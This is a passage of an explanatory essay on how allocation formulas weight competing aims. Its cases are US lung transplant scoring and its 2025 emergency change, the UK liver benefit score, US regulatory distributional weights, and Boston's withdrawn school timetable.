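Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used votes to train a rule directly in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four people played an investment game for money, often starting with unequal amounts, and voted on rules for sharing the returns. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find a rule that players would vote for, and it won majorities against several standard rules, including equal shares. But training for majority support does not protect a player whom the other three consistently outvote.

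A newer approach asks people about the objective as well as about what they want for themselves. In Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, each person reports how much they value the items on offer and how much they dislike inequality. Person i's overall value is

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (others' average lead over i) − βᵢ × (i's average lead over others),

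where uᵢ is the person's utility from their own items, and people who are behind count as zero in the first average and people who are ahead count as zero in the second. The designer then adds up the vs.

Suppose Ann and Bob can have utilities of (10, 2) or (5, 5). The first option has the higher plain total, 12 against 10. If Ann's β (her aversion to being ahead) is 0.1 and Bob's α (his aversion to being behind) is 0.4, the first option is worth 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 to Ann and 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 to Bob. Its total falls to 8, so the equal option wins with 10. But if Bob's α were 0.1, the first option would win by 10.4 to 10. People who report a stronger dislike of inequality therefore get more influence, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest answers. They also prove that the loss in the plain total is at most proportional to the level of inequality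 aversion, however many people take part, although a single individual can lose far more.

Most of these methods were built for one kind of problem. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, give this as a reason to seek a more general approach.

### Governments and cost-benefit analysis

Governments often compare policies by adding up what each person would pay to get the benefits or avoid the costs. Richer people can pay more, so their gains and losses tend to count for more. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice research that acknowledges this method would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The review still defends the method on the grounds that a policy with net benefits produces enough for the winners to compensate the losers. Manski calls this redistribution fictional.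 His objection is reasonable, because the losers gain nothing if the compensation is never paid.

*Distributional weights* are a more direct remedy. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, to let them multiply each group's gains and losses by

(median income / group's income)^1.4.

The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Suppose a regulation gives people with twice the median income $100 each and costs the same number of people with half the median income $60 each. Without weights, the net benefit is $40 for each pair of people. With weights, the gain counts as about $38 and the loss as about $158, so the regulation fails the cost-benefit test.

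In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revised circular, including its weights, and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe the effects on different groups separately. The restored version counts every dollar equally, which gives more weight to the welfare of richer people. If the exponent of 1.4 is right, the welfare of someone with twice the median income gets about 2.6 times the weight of the welfare of someone at the median. Supporters of the older approach can reply that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor than regulations. This is a good argument where the government actually makes the transfers.

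### Weighting the people who set the weights

Every method that combines people's views needs a rule for weighting each person. Freedman and colleagues count each participant's choices equally. Shirali and colleagues add up everyone's values with equal weight. Ge and colleagues represent each person's preferences as a vector of fixed magnitude, so people with strong feelings count no more than people with weak ones. A designer could let the participants choose the rule, but would then need another rule for combining their choices. Assigning weights to rival moral theories leads to a similar regress.

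The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner showed that repeated averaging can sometimes end the regress. Suppose patients think their own view should have 70% of the weight and the payers' view 30%, while payers think patients should have 40% and payers 60%. If the two proposals start with equal weight, their average gives patients 55%. Using that figure to weight the same proposals gives 56.5%, and the next round gives about 57%. The process settles where

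p = 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p),

so p = 4/7, or 57%. The starting weights make no difference to the final result.

A group can gain influence under this process by refusing to give weight to the other group's view. If the payers give their own view all the weight, the equation becomes p = 0.7p, and the patients end up with no weight. Someone also had to choose averaging as the method and decide that there were two groups. Using the same procedure to make those choices would raise the same questions again, so at some point the participants must rely on a rule they did not choose that way.

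Giving each person one vote is a natural way to settle the weights, because the case for impartiality between persons applies directly to voters. Equal votes do not imply equal weights on objectives, however. If most people think survival should count three times as much as cost, unequal weights are the impartial result.

### Who should have the authority?

Giving each voter an equal vote does not settle who should vote or whether to decide by voting at all. Young argues in *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People* that affected communities should direct the development of technology because they know which problems need solving. A separate argument is that fairness gives people a claim to a say in trade-offs that will leave them worse off.

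Supporters of participation disagree about what it should involve. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a study of software that assigns pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences can hinder justice and calls for fuller democratic participation. A parent who ranks five bad schools has not agreed that the choice should be limited to those five. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary widely, with no shared principles and little accountability.

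In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for broad participation, arguing that it duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that can be unjust, and can overlook important moral problems. He would prefer to make the public bodies that already govern these decisions more democratic. The food project gives some support to his worry about resources, because eight of the 23 participants dropped out of the later sessions when their schedules or jobs changed. People with little free time are likely to drop out of such projects first, and they may be the ones who most need the service.

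The objection that participation duplicates the legislature's work is weaker. A law that requires a housing agency to be fair and efficient does not specify whether homelessness should earn 15 points or 5, so the agency's staff or contractors have to decide. Participation at that stage informs a decision that the legislature left open. It can also be cheap if a public body consults a small paid panel selected to include people who would not volunteer.

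Experts have a strong claim to part of the decision. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes how, in welfare economics, values determine what counts as welfare and science determines what is known about a policy's consequences. A doctor knows the prognosis for a patient with past skin cancer, but most people in the kidney survey did not. Freedman and colleagues doubt, however, that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which ethicists, health professionals and the public differed significantly over which organ policies they preferred, so giving experts the whole decision would change the result, and the result would depend on which experts were chosen.

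In a public system, an accountable public body should probably set the weights, experts should predict the consequences, and affected people should be able to challenge the list of objectives as well as the weights. Weights set this way will not be stable. Those in Circular A-4 lasted less than fifteen months. Such changes make long-term planning harder, but voters had elected a president who rejected those weights, and democratic control has to include the power to change them.

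## What happened when urgency and survival got equal weight in US lung allocation?

In March 2023 the United States began to rank lung transplant candidates by a score that gives equal weight to how soon a patient is predicted to die without a transplant and how long the patient is predicted to live with one. The previous score had counted urgency twice as heavily as survival. The OPTN, the network that makes the rules, published its opinion survey, simulations, formulas and meeting minutes, so outsiders can follow the choice of equal weights from the first proposal to the results.

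### The old score and the new one

The old lung allocation score used two numbers. One, w, was the number of days a patient could expect to live during the next year without a transplant. The other, s, was the number of days the patient could expect to live during the first year after one. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describes the balance as two parts urgency to one part survival. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is

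100 × [2 × (365 − w) + s] / 1,095.

One day less of expected survival on the waiting list therefore raised the score as much as two days more of expected survival after a transplant. The old rules first sorted patients by zone and blood type, so the score affected their ranking only within those groups.

The new system has no zones. Whenever donor lungs become available, it adds up each patient's points, as *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) set out for the network's Board.

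| What earns points | Maximum, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20 |
| Being hard to match by blood type, antibodies or height | 5 each |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Placement efficiency: travel costs, other effects of distance | 5 each |

Federal regulations require the network to rank patients by urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently. They don't specify how much each aim should count, so the lung committee had to decide.

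### The pairwise comparison exercise

The committee first surveyed people using a method called the *analytic hierarchy process*. Participants compare goals two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

Suppose someone rates urgency and survival as equal, urgency as 5 times as important as efficiency, and survival as 3 times as important as efficiency. These ratings are slightly inconsistent, since two equal goals should outrank efficiency by the same margin. The method averages out the inconsistency by multiplying each goal's ratings against all three goals (counting 1 against itself) and taking the cube root, because there are three goals. This gives 1.71 for urgency, 1.44 for survival and 0.41 for efficiency. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 48%, 41% and 11%.

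The exercise drew 196 participants in the summer of 2020. About 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The average participant took eight minutes to make sixteen comparisons. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey".

Members of the general public split the weight between urgency and survival 36 to 64, almost the reverse of the old score. Hospital professionals split it 56 to 44. Every group gave survival more than the one-third it had under the old score.

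The overall result depended on how participants were weighted. If everyone counts equally, hospital professionals' views dominate because they were the largest group. Alcorn therefore also gave six groups equal weight, which put priority for children first with 22%, followed by survival with 19%, urgency and being hard to match with 18% each, former donors with 11% and efficiency with 10%. But this method also distorts the result, because it gives staff of organ recovery organisations a sixth of the total weight however few of them took part. Those staff put former donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last.

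Miller and Alcorn later told the Board that most people had rated urgency and survival equally important and that the community wanted each to make up about a quarter of the score. The earlier report only partly supports this. It describes wide disagreement, with patients and hospital professionals giving extreme ratings in both directions. Averaging such ratings can produce nearly equal weights even if few people consider the two equally important. The group-weighted shares were also 18% and 19%, not 25%. The committee's members had favoured urgency by 27% to 10%, but their listed weights add up to only 91%, so one of the figures may be wrong.

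Participants had also compared treating the sickest first with favouring patients likely to survive for at least a year, but the committee applied their answers to a prediction covering five years. One participant had written, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes." Several others had asked for a longer period, so the change had some support, but nobody knows how participants would have weighted urgency and survival over five years. Another participant rejected the choice altogether, arguing that what matters is the difference between survival with a transplant and survival without one.

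### What the simulations predicted

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data, simulated the old rules and six versions of the new score.

| Rules | Waiting-list deaths | Deaths within two years of transplant | Median distance, nautical miles | Lungs likely to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 | 81% |
| 1 to 1, efficiency 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 | 79% |
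| 1 to 1, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 | 73% |
| 1 to 1, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 | 69% |
| 2 to 1, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 | 78% |
| 2 to 1, efficiency 15% | 236 | 24.07% | 288 | 74% |
| 2 to 1, efficiency 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 | 71% |

Every version cut waiting-list deaths by more than a third. Most of that reduction must come from what the versions share, such as the end of the zones, because the choice between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 weights changes the number of deaths by only about 30.

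On these figures, 2 to 1 looks like the better choice. With efficiency at 10%, it results in 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list, while 1 to 1 lowers the two-year death rate after transplant by 0.27 percentage points. It would take roughly 10,700 transplants for that reduction to save 29 lives. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist*, a study of registry data, counts 6,398 adult lung transplants between March 2022 and September 2024. At that pace, the simulation would have had to cover more than four years for 1 to 1 to make up for the additional waiting-list deaths.

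The 0.27-point difference may not be real either. Under the 2 to 1 ratio, the two-year death rate rises from 23.71% to 24.07% and then falls to 23.86% as the weight on efficiency increases, which suggests that the simulation produces swings of this size by chance.

Miller and Alcorn nevertheless report that combined survival was highest when urgency and survival got 25 points each, and this was one of the committee's main reasons for choosing a 1 to 1 ratio. Their calculation combines one-year survival on the waiting list with two-year survival after a transplant, and it may count people differently from the table. A two-year window could also hide some of the benefit of selecting for five-year survival.

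The committee's other reasons were the pairwise comparison exercise and the ethical aim of getting the most use from scarce organs. During public comment, some people objected that doctors can predict survival after a transplant less reliably than survival on the waiting list. The figures partly support this objection. Given two patients, the five-year model correctly predicts which one will live longer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The one-year model is correct about 61% of the time, so using the longer period reduced accuracy only slightly.

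Predicting survival poorly does not by itself justify giving it less weight. If the predictions accurately reflect their uncertainty, they will be similar for most patients, so survival will have less influence on the ranking at any given weight. The stronger objection is that a weak model may badly misjudge patients with unusual conditions. The network lets these patients' doctors apply to a review board for a different score.

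### Equal weights on a curve and a straight line

Urgency and survival have the same maximum, but patients earn the points in different ways. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas. With w as before and s now covering five years (1,826 days), the score that took effect in 2023 was

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − w/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 25 × s / 1,826.

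The 25 at the front of each formula is the weight. The other 25, in the urgency formula, sets the steepness of the curve.

Suppose Ruth can expect to live 200 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,200 days of the five years after one. For Sam, the figures are 300 and 1,500 days. Ruth gets 3.4 points for urgency and 16.4 for survival, and Sam gets 0.8 and 20.5. If they score the same on everything else, Sam ranks higher.

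| Urgency scale | Weights, urgency and survival | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve (the policy) | 25 and 25 | 19.9 | 21.3 |
| Straight line | 25 and 25 | 27.7 | 25.0 |
| Steep curve | 33.3 and 16.7 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

Ruth would rank higher if the committee had either scored urgency on a straight line or kept the 2-to-1 ratio. For this pair, the shape of the urgency scale matters as much as the weights that people debated.

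The urgency curve is nearly flat for most of its length. A patient gets half of the urgency points only when their expected survival without a transplant falls to about 74 days. For someone with 300 expected days, losing one of them raises the score as much as 1.2 extra days after a transplant. That figure rises to 2.9 at 200 expected days, 6.9 at 100, and 12.9 at 30. Under the old score it was 2 for everyone. So for patients with fewer than about 240 expected days, "1 to 1" gives each lost day more weight than "2 to 1" did.

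Urgency did not necessarily gain influence overall, because measuring post-transplant survival over five years instead of one gave survival far more room to affect the ranking. Two patients' expected survival after a transplant can differ by hundreds of days over five years but by far fewer over one year.

Miller and Alcorn explain the curve by the purpose of each measure. Survival measures how much good an organ does, so they count every extra day the same. They treat urgency as a question of fair access. A patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chance with each day, while a patient who can wait 100 days loses 1%. This is a good reason for some kind of curve, but it implies that a day should count 25 times as much at four days as at 100, and under the formula it counts only about 2.3 times as much.

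An objective can have a large weight but little influence on the ranking, as happens among children under 12. The network had no reliable survival predictions for them, so it sorted them into two classes of urgency. The more urgent class gets 1.9 of the 25 urgency points and the other gets 0.4. All of them get the same 18.6 points for survival. Survival therefore has no influence on how these children rank against each other, despite its weight of 25, and urgency can separate them by at most 1.5 points unless a review board grants an exception. During public comment, some people worried that teenagers, who can earn all 25 urgency points, would move ahead of the younger children. The simulations predicted fewer waiting-list deaths in both age groups.

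### Results since March 2023

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality under the new score. One of its authors, Matthew Hartwig, has chaired the lung committee. The simulations also showed lower mortality, but they showed the transplant rate falling, from 1.77 to 1.60 transplants for each year a patient spends waiting.

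These results cannot show whether 1 to 1 was the right choice. On the same day, the new system also removed the zones, extended the survival prediction from one year to five, and added points for height and antibodies. Nobody ran the new system with a ratio of 2 to 1 for comparison. Surgeons have also been using more lungs from donors whose hearts have stopped, which would tend to raise transplant rates under any score.

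The rating scale for blood type caused an early problem for patients with type O. The committee gave blood type, antibodies and height 5 points each and used the same steep curve for all three. On that curve, a patient who could accept about half of all donors, as people with type O roughly can, got only about half a point. The old rules had protected these patients by offering lungs first to people with the donor's exact blood type. After the change, their transplant rate fell. In September 2023 the network kept blood type's stated weight at 5% but raised the score for type O to the full 5 points, and the transplant rate for these patients improved.

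Another problem was that the people who place organs did not always follow the ranking. In *allocation out of sequence*, the organisation that recovers an organ skips patients at the top of the list and offers it to someone lower down, so the weights do not determine who receives it. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* that the practice was growing and tended to send medically complex lungs to less urgent patients. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024.

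Skipping can save a lung that might otherwise be wasted. Without zones, the patients at the top of a list may be at many different hospitals. One committee member calculated that working through the top 20 places could take at least 11 hours, because hospitals have an hour to answer the first offers and then half an hour for each patient.

### The emergency vote of November 2025

In October 2025 HRSA reported that skipping had increased as the new score was introduced. The lung committee responded with ideas including more simulations, a strategy for all organs, and improvements that the Board had approved but not yet put into effect. The Board asked for a policy proposal by 20 November, according to the committee's minutes of 13 November (OPTN, 2025).

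The committee met again on 17 November, and the minutes (OPTN, 2025) show its reluctance. Members pointed out that skipping had declined over the previous two months without any change to the score. In HRSA's own graphs, compliance seemed to dip temporarily whenever the rules for any organ changed. An analyst from the Scientific Registry warned that putting more weight on distance could make skipping worse by reducing access for short patients and those with blood type O. Short patients already get fewer transplants, and this mostly affects women.

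HRSA's representatives answered that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting lists and exposed the network to lawsuits. They also doubted that anyone could credit the new score with the improvements since 2023. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the claim that the score caused the increase in skipping.

Twelve members voted to leave the score alone and keep monitoring, and the minutes record no vote for any of the three proposed changes. The vice chair then asked which change they would choose if the Board insisted. Nine chose to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Later accounts that the committee unanimously opposed the change describe the first vote accurately but usually omit the second.

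On 20 November the Board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback option as an emergency measure, although the committee had "unanimously expressed discomfort", according to the Board's meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). The official aim was to shorten journeys and put fewer hospitals near the top of each list, so that organisations would find the ranking easier to follow. In the simulations, the option cut the median distance by about 100 nautical miles and the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly, within the margin of error. Two fewer hospitals is a small gain, and the simulations did not test whether organisations would then skip fewer patients.

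### How much five more points for distance matter

To make room for the extra 5 points, the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The weights on urgency and survival fell from 25 to 23.61 each, and children's points fell from 20 to 18.89. This change doesn't affect the order of any two patients at the same hospital, so Sam still ranks above Ruth, by 20.2 to 18.7.

Between patients at different hospitals, the change is larger than the move from 10% to 15% suggests, because the network also replaced the distance scales. The formulas in OPTN's *Update* give these points:

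| Distance from the donor, nautical miles | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

The gap between a hospital 400 miles away and one 1,000 miles away has grown from 1.25 points to 9. Raising the weight without changing the scales would have made it 1.9, so the new scale accounts for most of the increase. To rank above a patient at the nearer hospital with 300 expected days without a transplant, an otherwise equal patient at the farther hospital used to need fewer than about 241 expected days and now needs fewer than about 94.

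The 81% weight for distance under the old rules causes a similar confusion. Stewart and colleagues measured it over a range of 4,415 nautical miles, which is farther than lungs normally travel. Each mile counts the same in their formula, so if the longest distance is 1,000 miles instead, distance contributes about 18 rather than 81, against 19 for everything else, and its share falls to about 49%. Alcorn notes in his report on the exercise that over shorter ranges distance still counted for more than any other factor, but for far less than 81%. Miller and Alcorn left out this qualification when they compared the 81% with the 10% proposed for the new score, and the omission made the reform look more drastic than it was.

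### Public comment and what has happened since

The change took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the emergency vote, and public comment opened on 20 May. Many comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* ask the Board to restore the earlier weights. Many share wording with a template from *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a campaign page by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. People sent nearly 350 comments through the campaign, which is evidence of strong feeling among patients but not of several hundred independent assessments. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also criticised the lack of evidence for the change and the use of the emergency procedure.

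Some of the critics disagree about the balance between urgency and survival. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, think the score already puts too much weight on long-term survival. They argue that it disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs, who can decline quickly and benefit greatly from a transplant, even though they don't live as long afterwards as younger recipients. In their view, putting more weight on distance makes this worse, because these patients may need offers from farther away.

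Neeraj Sinha, whose institution belongs to the network, wants to keep the 1 to 1 ratio. Sinha thinks hospitals transplant patients too late, when they are too ill to benefit fully, and expected the new ratio to discourage this. It has not. Sinha says this is because the score only affects patients already on the list, while doctors decide when to refer them and hospitals earn money from keeping the sickest alive until a transplant. The steep urgency curve may also contribute, since each further decline raises a patient's score more than the last.

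Sinha also proposes that if distance keeps its 15%, the extra points should come entirely from children, whose 20 points would fall to 15. Sinha says this wouldn't disadvantage children in practice because no adult could overcome even a 15-point advantage, but under the formulas an adult could. An adult with 30 expected days gets 18.9 urgency points at the earlier weight, and a child in the less urgent class gets 0.4. If they are equal on everything else, the child ranks first with 20 points for age, by 20.4 to 18.9, but the adult ranks first if the child gets only 15, by 18.9 to 15.4.

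It may take some time to learn whether the change has caused deaths. HRSA suggested that the effects could be visible in data within about two months. The Scientific Registry's analyst replied that deaths on the lung waiting list are too rare for a small change to be detectable that soon, and that patients who wait longer may reach surgery in worse condition without appearing in the death figures. At a Board meeting on 5 June 2026, summarised in OPTN (2026), a member asked for separate data on each organ to judge the emergency action.

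Public comment closed on 3 July. The summary of the Board's 18 June agenda by OPTN (2026) lists no vote on the lung score, and a search for later decisions found none. Under the emergency vote, the change expires in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. If it expires, urgency and survival will each return from 23.61 points to 25.

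## What are the risks of building a disputed principle into automated policy?

The lung committee knew that it was choosing between urgency and survival, and it published the weights. Other designers settle similar disputes without noticing, for instance by deciding how many years of survival to count. Once the choice is built into software, it applies to everyone, and patients may find it hard to see or challenge. Britain's scheme for allocating donor livers has had most of these problems since 2018. In Boston, by contrast, parents saw the result of a plan for new school hours before it took effect, which led the city to drop it in 2017.

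### A moral choice in a technical setting

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals that the health service considered for a national scheme. Ranking by *need* favours the patients who would die soonest without a transplant, ranking by *utility* those who would live longest with one, and ranking by *benefit* those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. The Trust says the goals can't be given equal weight because "they would each pick a different person".

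NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that a working group recommended benefit in November 2014. For each available liver, the scheme gives most adult patients a *transplant benefit score*,

benefit = s − w,

where s is how long the patient can expect to live with that liver and w is how long without a transplant. Both count only the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

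Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one. This choice can decide who gets the liver. In a hypothetical case, Nadia, who is 28, would live another 5 years on average without a transplant and 35 with one, while Colin, who is 62, would live 2 years without one and 15 with one. If the yearly risk of death is constant, someone with an average of m years left can expect to live m(1 − e^(−H/m)) of the next H years.

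| Years counted | Nadia's gain | Colin's gain | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | Colin |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Colin |
| 20 | 10.3 | 9.0 | Nadia |
| Whole lifetime | 30 | 13 | Nadia |

Most of Nadia's gain comes after the fifth year, so the score does not count it. Even doubling the limit would not change the order for this pair.

The limit also affects the balance between need and utility. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The formula gives equal weight to expected survival with a transplant (s) and without one (w), but s varies little between most groups, so the ranking depends mostly on w. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, so they rank lower.

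A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), later found that the predicted benefit was greater for some older patients who were too well to join the waiting list than for many severely ill younger ones. One liver specialist exaggerated in telling the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. At the scheme's average pace, the 133 account for about one in seven of the transplants that the score directs. Whether that is too few depends on how many young adults were waiting and how ill they were.

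In the developers' defence, every prediction needs a time limit, and predictions become less reliable over longer periods. Counting a whole lifetime isn't neutral either, because it can put a young patient who could wait ahead of an older one who is about to die. These are good reasons to debate the limit openly. A lack of data is a weaker reason for the limit now than it was in 2014, as PSC Support and six other patient groups told the health service in 2025.

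### How the score treated patients with cancer

The model also had a flaw unrelated to any disputed principle. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter in The Lancet, showed that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival on the waiting list lowers the benefit score. For the first three years, apart from a suspension during the Covid pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

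Narayanan and colleagues think this may have happened because the developers used separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, based on different data. Each formula could look sensible on its own, and the fault shows up only when someone enters the same patient into both.

A reader's comment on their essay cites a defence by Raj and colleagues, who wrote in The Lancet that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and that the cancer can return after an early transplant. Those reasons could justify a lower priority for many of them, but they don't explain why a cancer diagnosis should add to a patient's expected survival when everything else stays the same.

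The health service recalculated the formulas in October 2022. Seven months later it had to intervene again and set one factor, whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, to zero.

### One rule for everyone at once

The National Liver Offering Scheme repeated its misjudgment of cancer across the country, whereas a doctor who made the same mistake would have harmed only their own patients. Smaller errors spread just as fast. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* describes an untested change introduced into the liver software on 11 September 2019, alongside updates for kidneys and pancreases. The change altered how many patients appeared as candidates for each liver, and staff took eight days to remove it.

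An automated policy can apply one disputed value judgement to every case. If seven transplant centres take different views of age, younger patients will do badly at some and well at others, but a single national rule will disadvantage the same people everywhere. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, 2022) raises a related worry about hiring. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all use the same software, the chance is 20%.

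The best reply is that uniformity is part of treating people equally, because when centres follow different rules, a patient's chances depend on their address. A single rule is also quicker to correct. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the health service announced that urgently ill children would go ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had been waiting up to five times as long as adults, and officials expect the change to increase child heart transplants by a third. The change took one decision, though it followed sustained pressure from doctors and families.

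### The Boston school timetable

In 2017 Boston's school district asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to redesign its school hours. The team was Arthur Delarue, Sébastien Martin and Dimitris Bertsimas, who had helped define the price of fairness. Their software for planning bus routes had already allowed the district to run 50 fewer buses and save about $5 million a year. Setting school hours was harder because one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times, so a better time for one school can mean a worse time for another.

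The school committee wanted more high school students to start after 8 a.m., because early starts cut into teenagers' sleep, and fewer young children to finish after 4 p.m. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many pupils in special education, and to spend any transport savings in classrooms. In December 2017 it approved this policy unanimously, and the district published the timetable the software had produced. The share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from about a quarter to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%.

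The timetable would have changed the hours of about 85% of schools. Some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15 a.m. and finished in the early afternoon, so working parents would have had to find hours of childcare. Thousands of people signed a petition, and angry parents filled a public meeting. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable.

The committee's aims help explain the result. For young children, it had asked only that school not finish late. A 1:15 finish meets that aim as well as a 3:30 finish, so the software could use elementary schools to fill the early bus runs. The aims also did not include sparing families a large change. The committee members could agree unanimously on the aims because each was hard to oppose by itself, but they had not agreed on what families should give up for each one.

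Civil rights groups, including the Boston branch of the NAACP, argued that the plan would hurt low-income parents who could not change their working hours. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union and Joi Ito of MIT replied in the Boston Globe that the existing hours already favoured better-off families, and that the software had done what officials asked. Both sides may have been right, since a plan can spread inconvenient hours more evenly and still leave a particular poor family without childcare. Most high school students, who were not the people filling the meeting, also lost out when the plan was withdrawn, because they kept their early starts.

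### Scores that patients cannot see or challenge

Boston's parents could look up their school's new hours and knew which official to complain to, but liver patients had no comparable information. Narayanan and colleagues cite a Financial Times report about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who found out by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors did not understand the score and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand.

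She eventually found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built, and used it to see how the score treated younger patients. The formula uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, but anyone can change the age and see how the score changes without following all the mathematics.

Appeals create a problem that calculators don't, because every patient who moves up the list pushes somebody else down, and confident patients with supportive doctors are likely to appeal more often. A panel that publishes its grounds for exceptions can reduce this problem but not remove it. Having no appeals is also unfair, because it leaves patients with unusual conditions to suffer the consequences of the model's mistakes.

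### Settings that outlast the reasons for them

Officials often find it easier to agree on a change than to put it into software. In September 2025, PSC Support complained in *NLOS*, its response to a draft official review, that adjustments to the liver scheme were still pending more than five years after the experts agreed on them. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults.

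The draft recommended replacing the benefit score with a simpler one based on need, which would also take account of quality of life. It advised against using age as an unadjusted factor, and called for an appeals process and a calculator that patients could use. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced at the end of the year that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter about cancer patients. A search in early December 2026 found no sign that a new scheme had started. The known changes to the score itself are therefore the 2022 recalculation and the 2023 correction, neither of which removed the five-year limit.

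The delay would matter less if the current scheme were clearly better than the old one. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it has saved lives, but suspect that this is due to national sharing and better estimates of need. The official figures are mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

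Slow change has some advantages, because patients can plan around a stable rule and officials can't easily rewrite it to suit a friend. An expiry date, like the one on the emergency change to the lung score, keeps some of that stability but requires officials to review the rule.

### People adapt to the score

A score gives people a reason to change whatever it measures. Since 2006 Germany has ranked most liver patients by the MELD score, which combines three blood tests:

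MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43.

Bilirubin and the INR, a measure of clotting, reflect how well the liver is working, and creatinine reflects how well the kidneys are. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the rules set creatinine at 4 for any patient who has recently had dialysis. If a doctor falsely reports dialysis for a patient whose creatinine is 1, the score rises by 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40.

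In 2012 investigators discovered that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified records to move their patients up the transplant waiting list, in some cases by recording dialysis that never took place. The number of deceased donors fell by about 16% the following year, probably in part because people had lost trust in the transplant system. Parliament then made such falsification a crime.

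Doctors can also manipulate a system without scores, for example by exaggerating a patient's condition to a colleague on the phone, which leaves less evidence. The German investigators knew which entries affected the ranking and could compare them with hospital records. The greater danger may be that doctors adapt without breaking any rule, for example by choosing a treatment partly because it earns points.

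### What the formula leaves out

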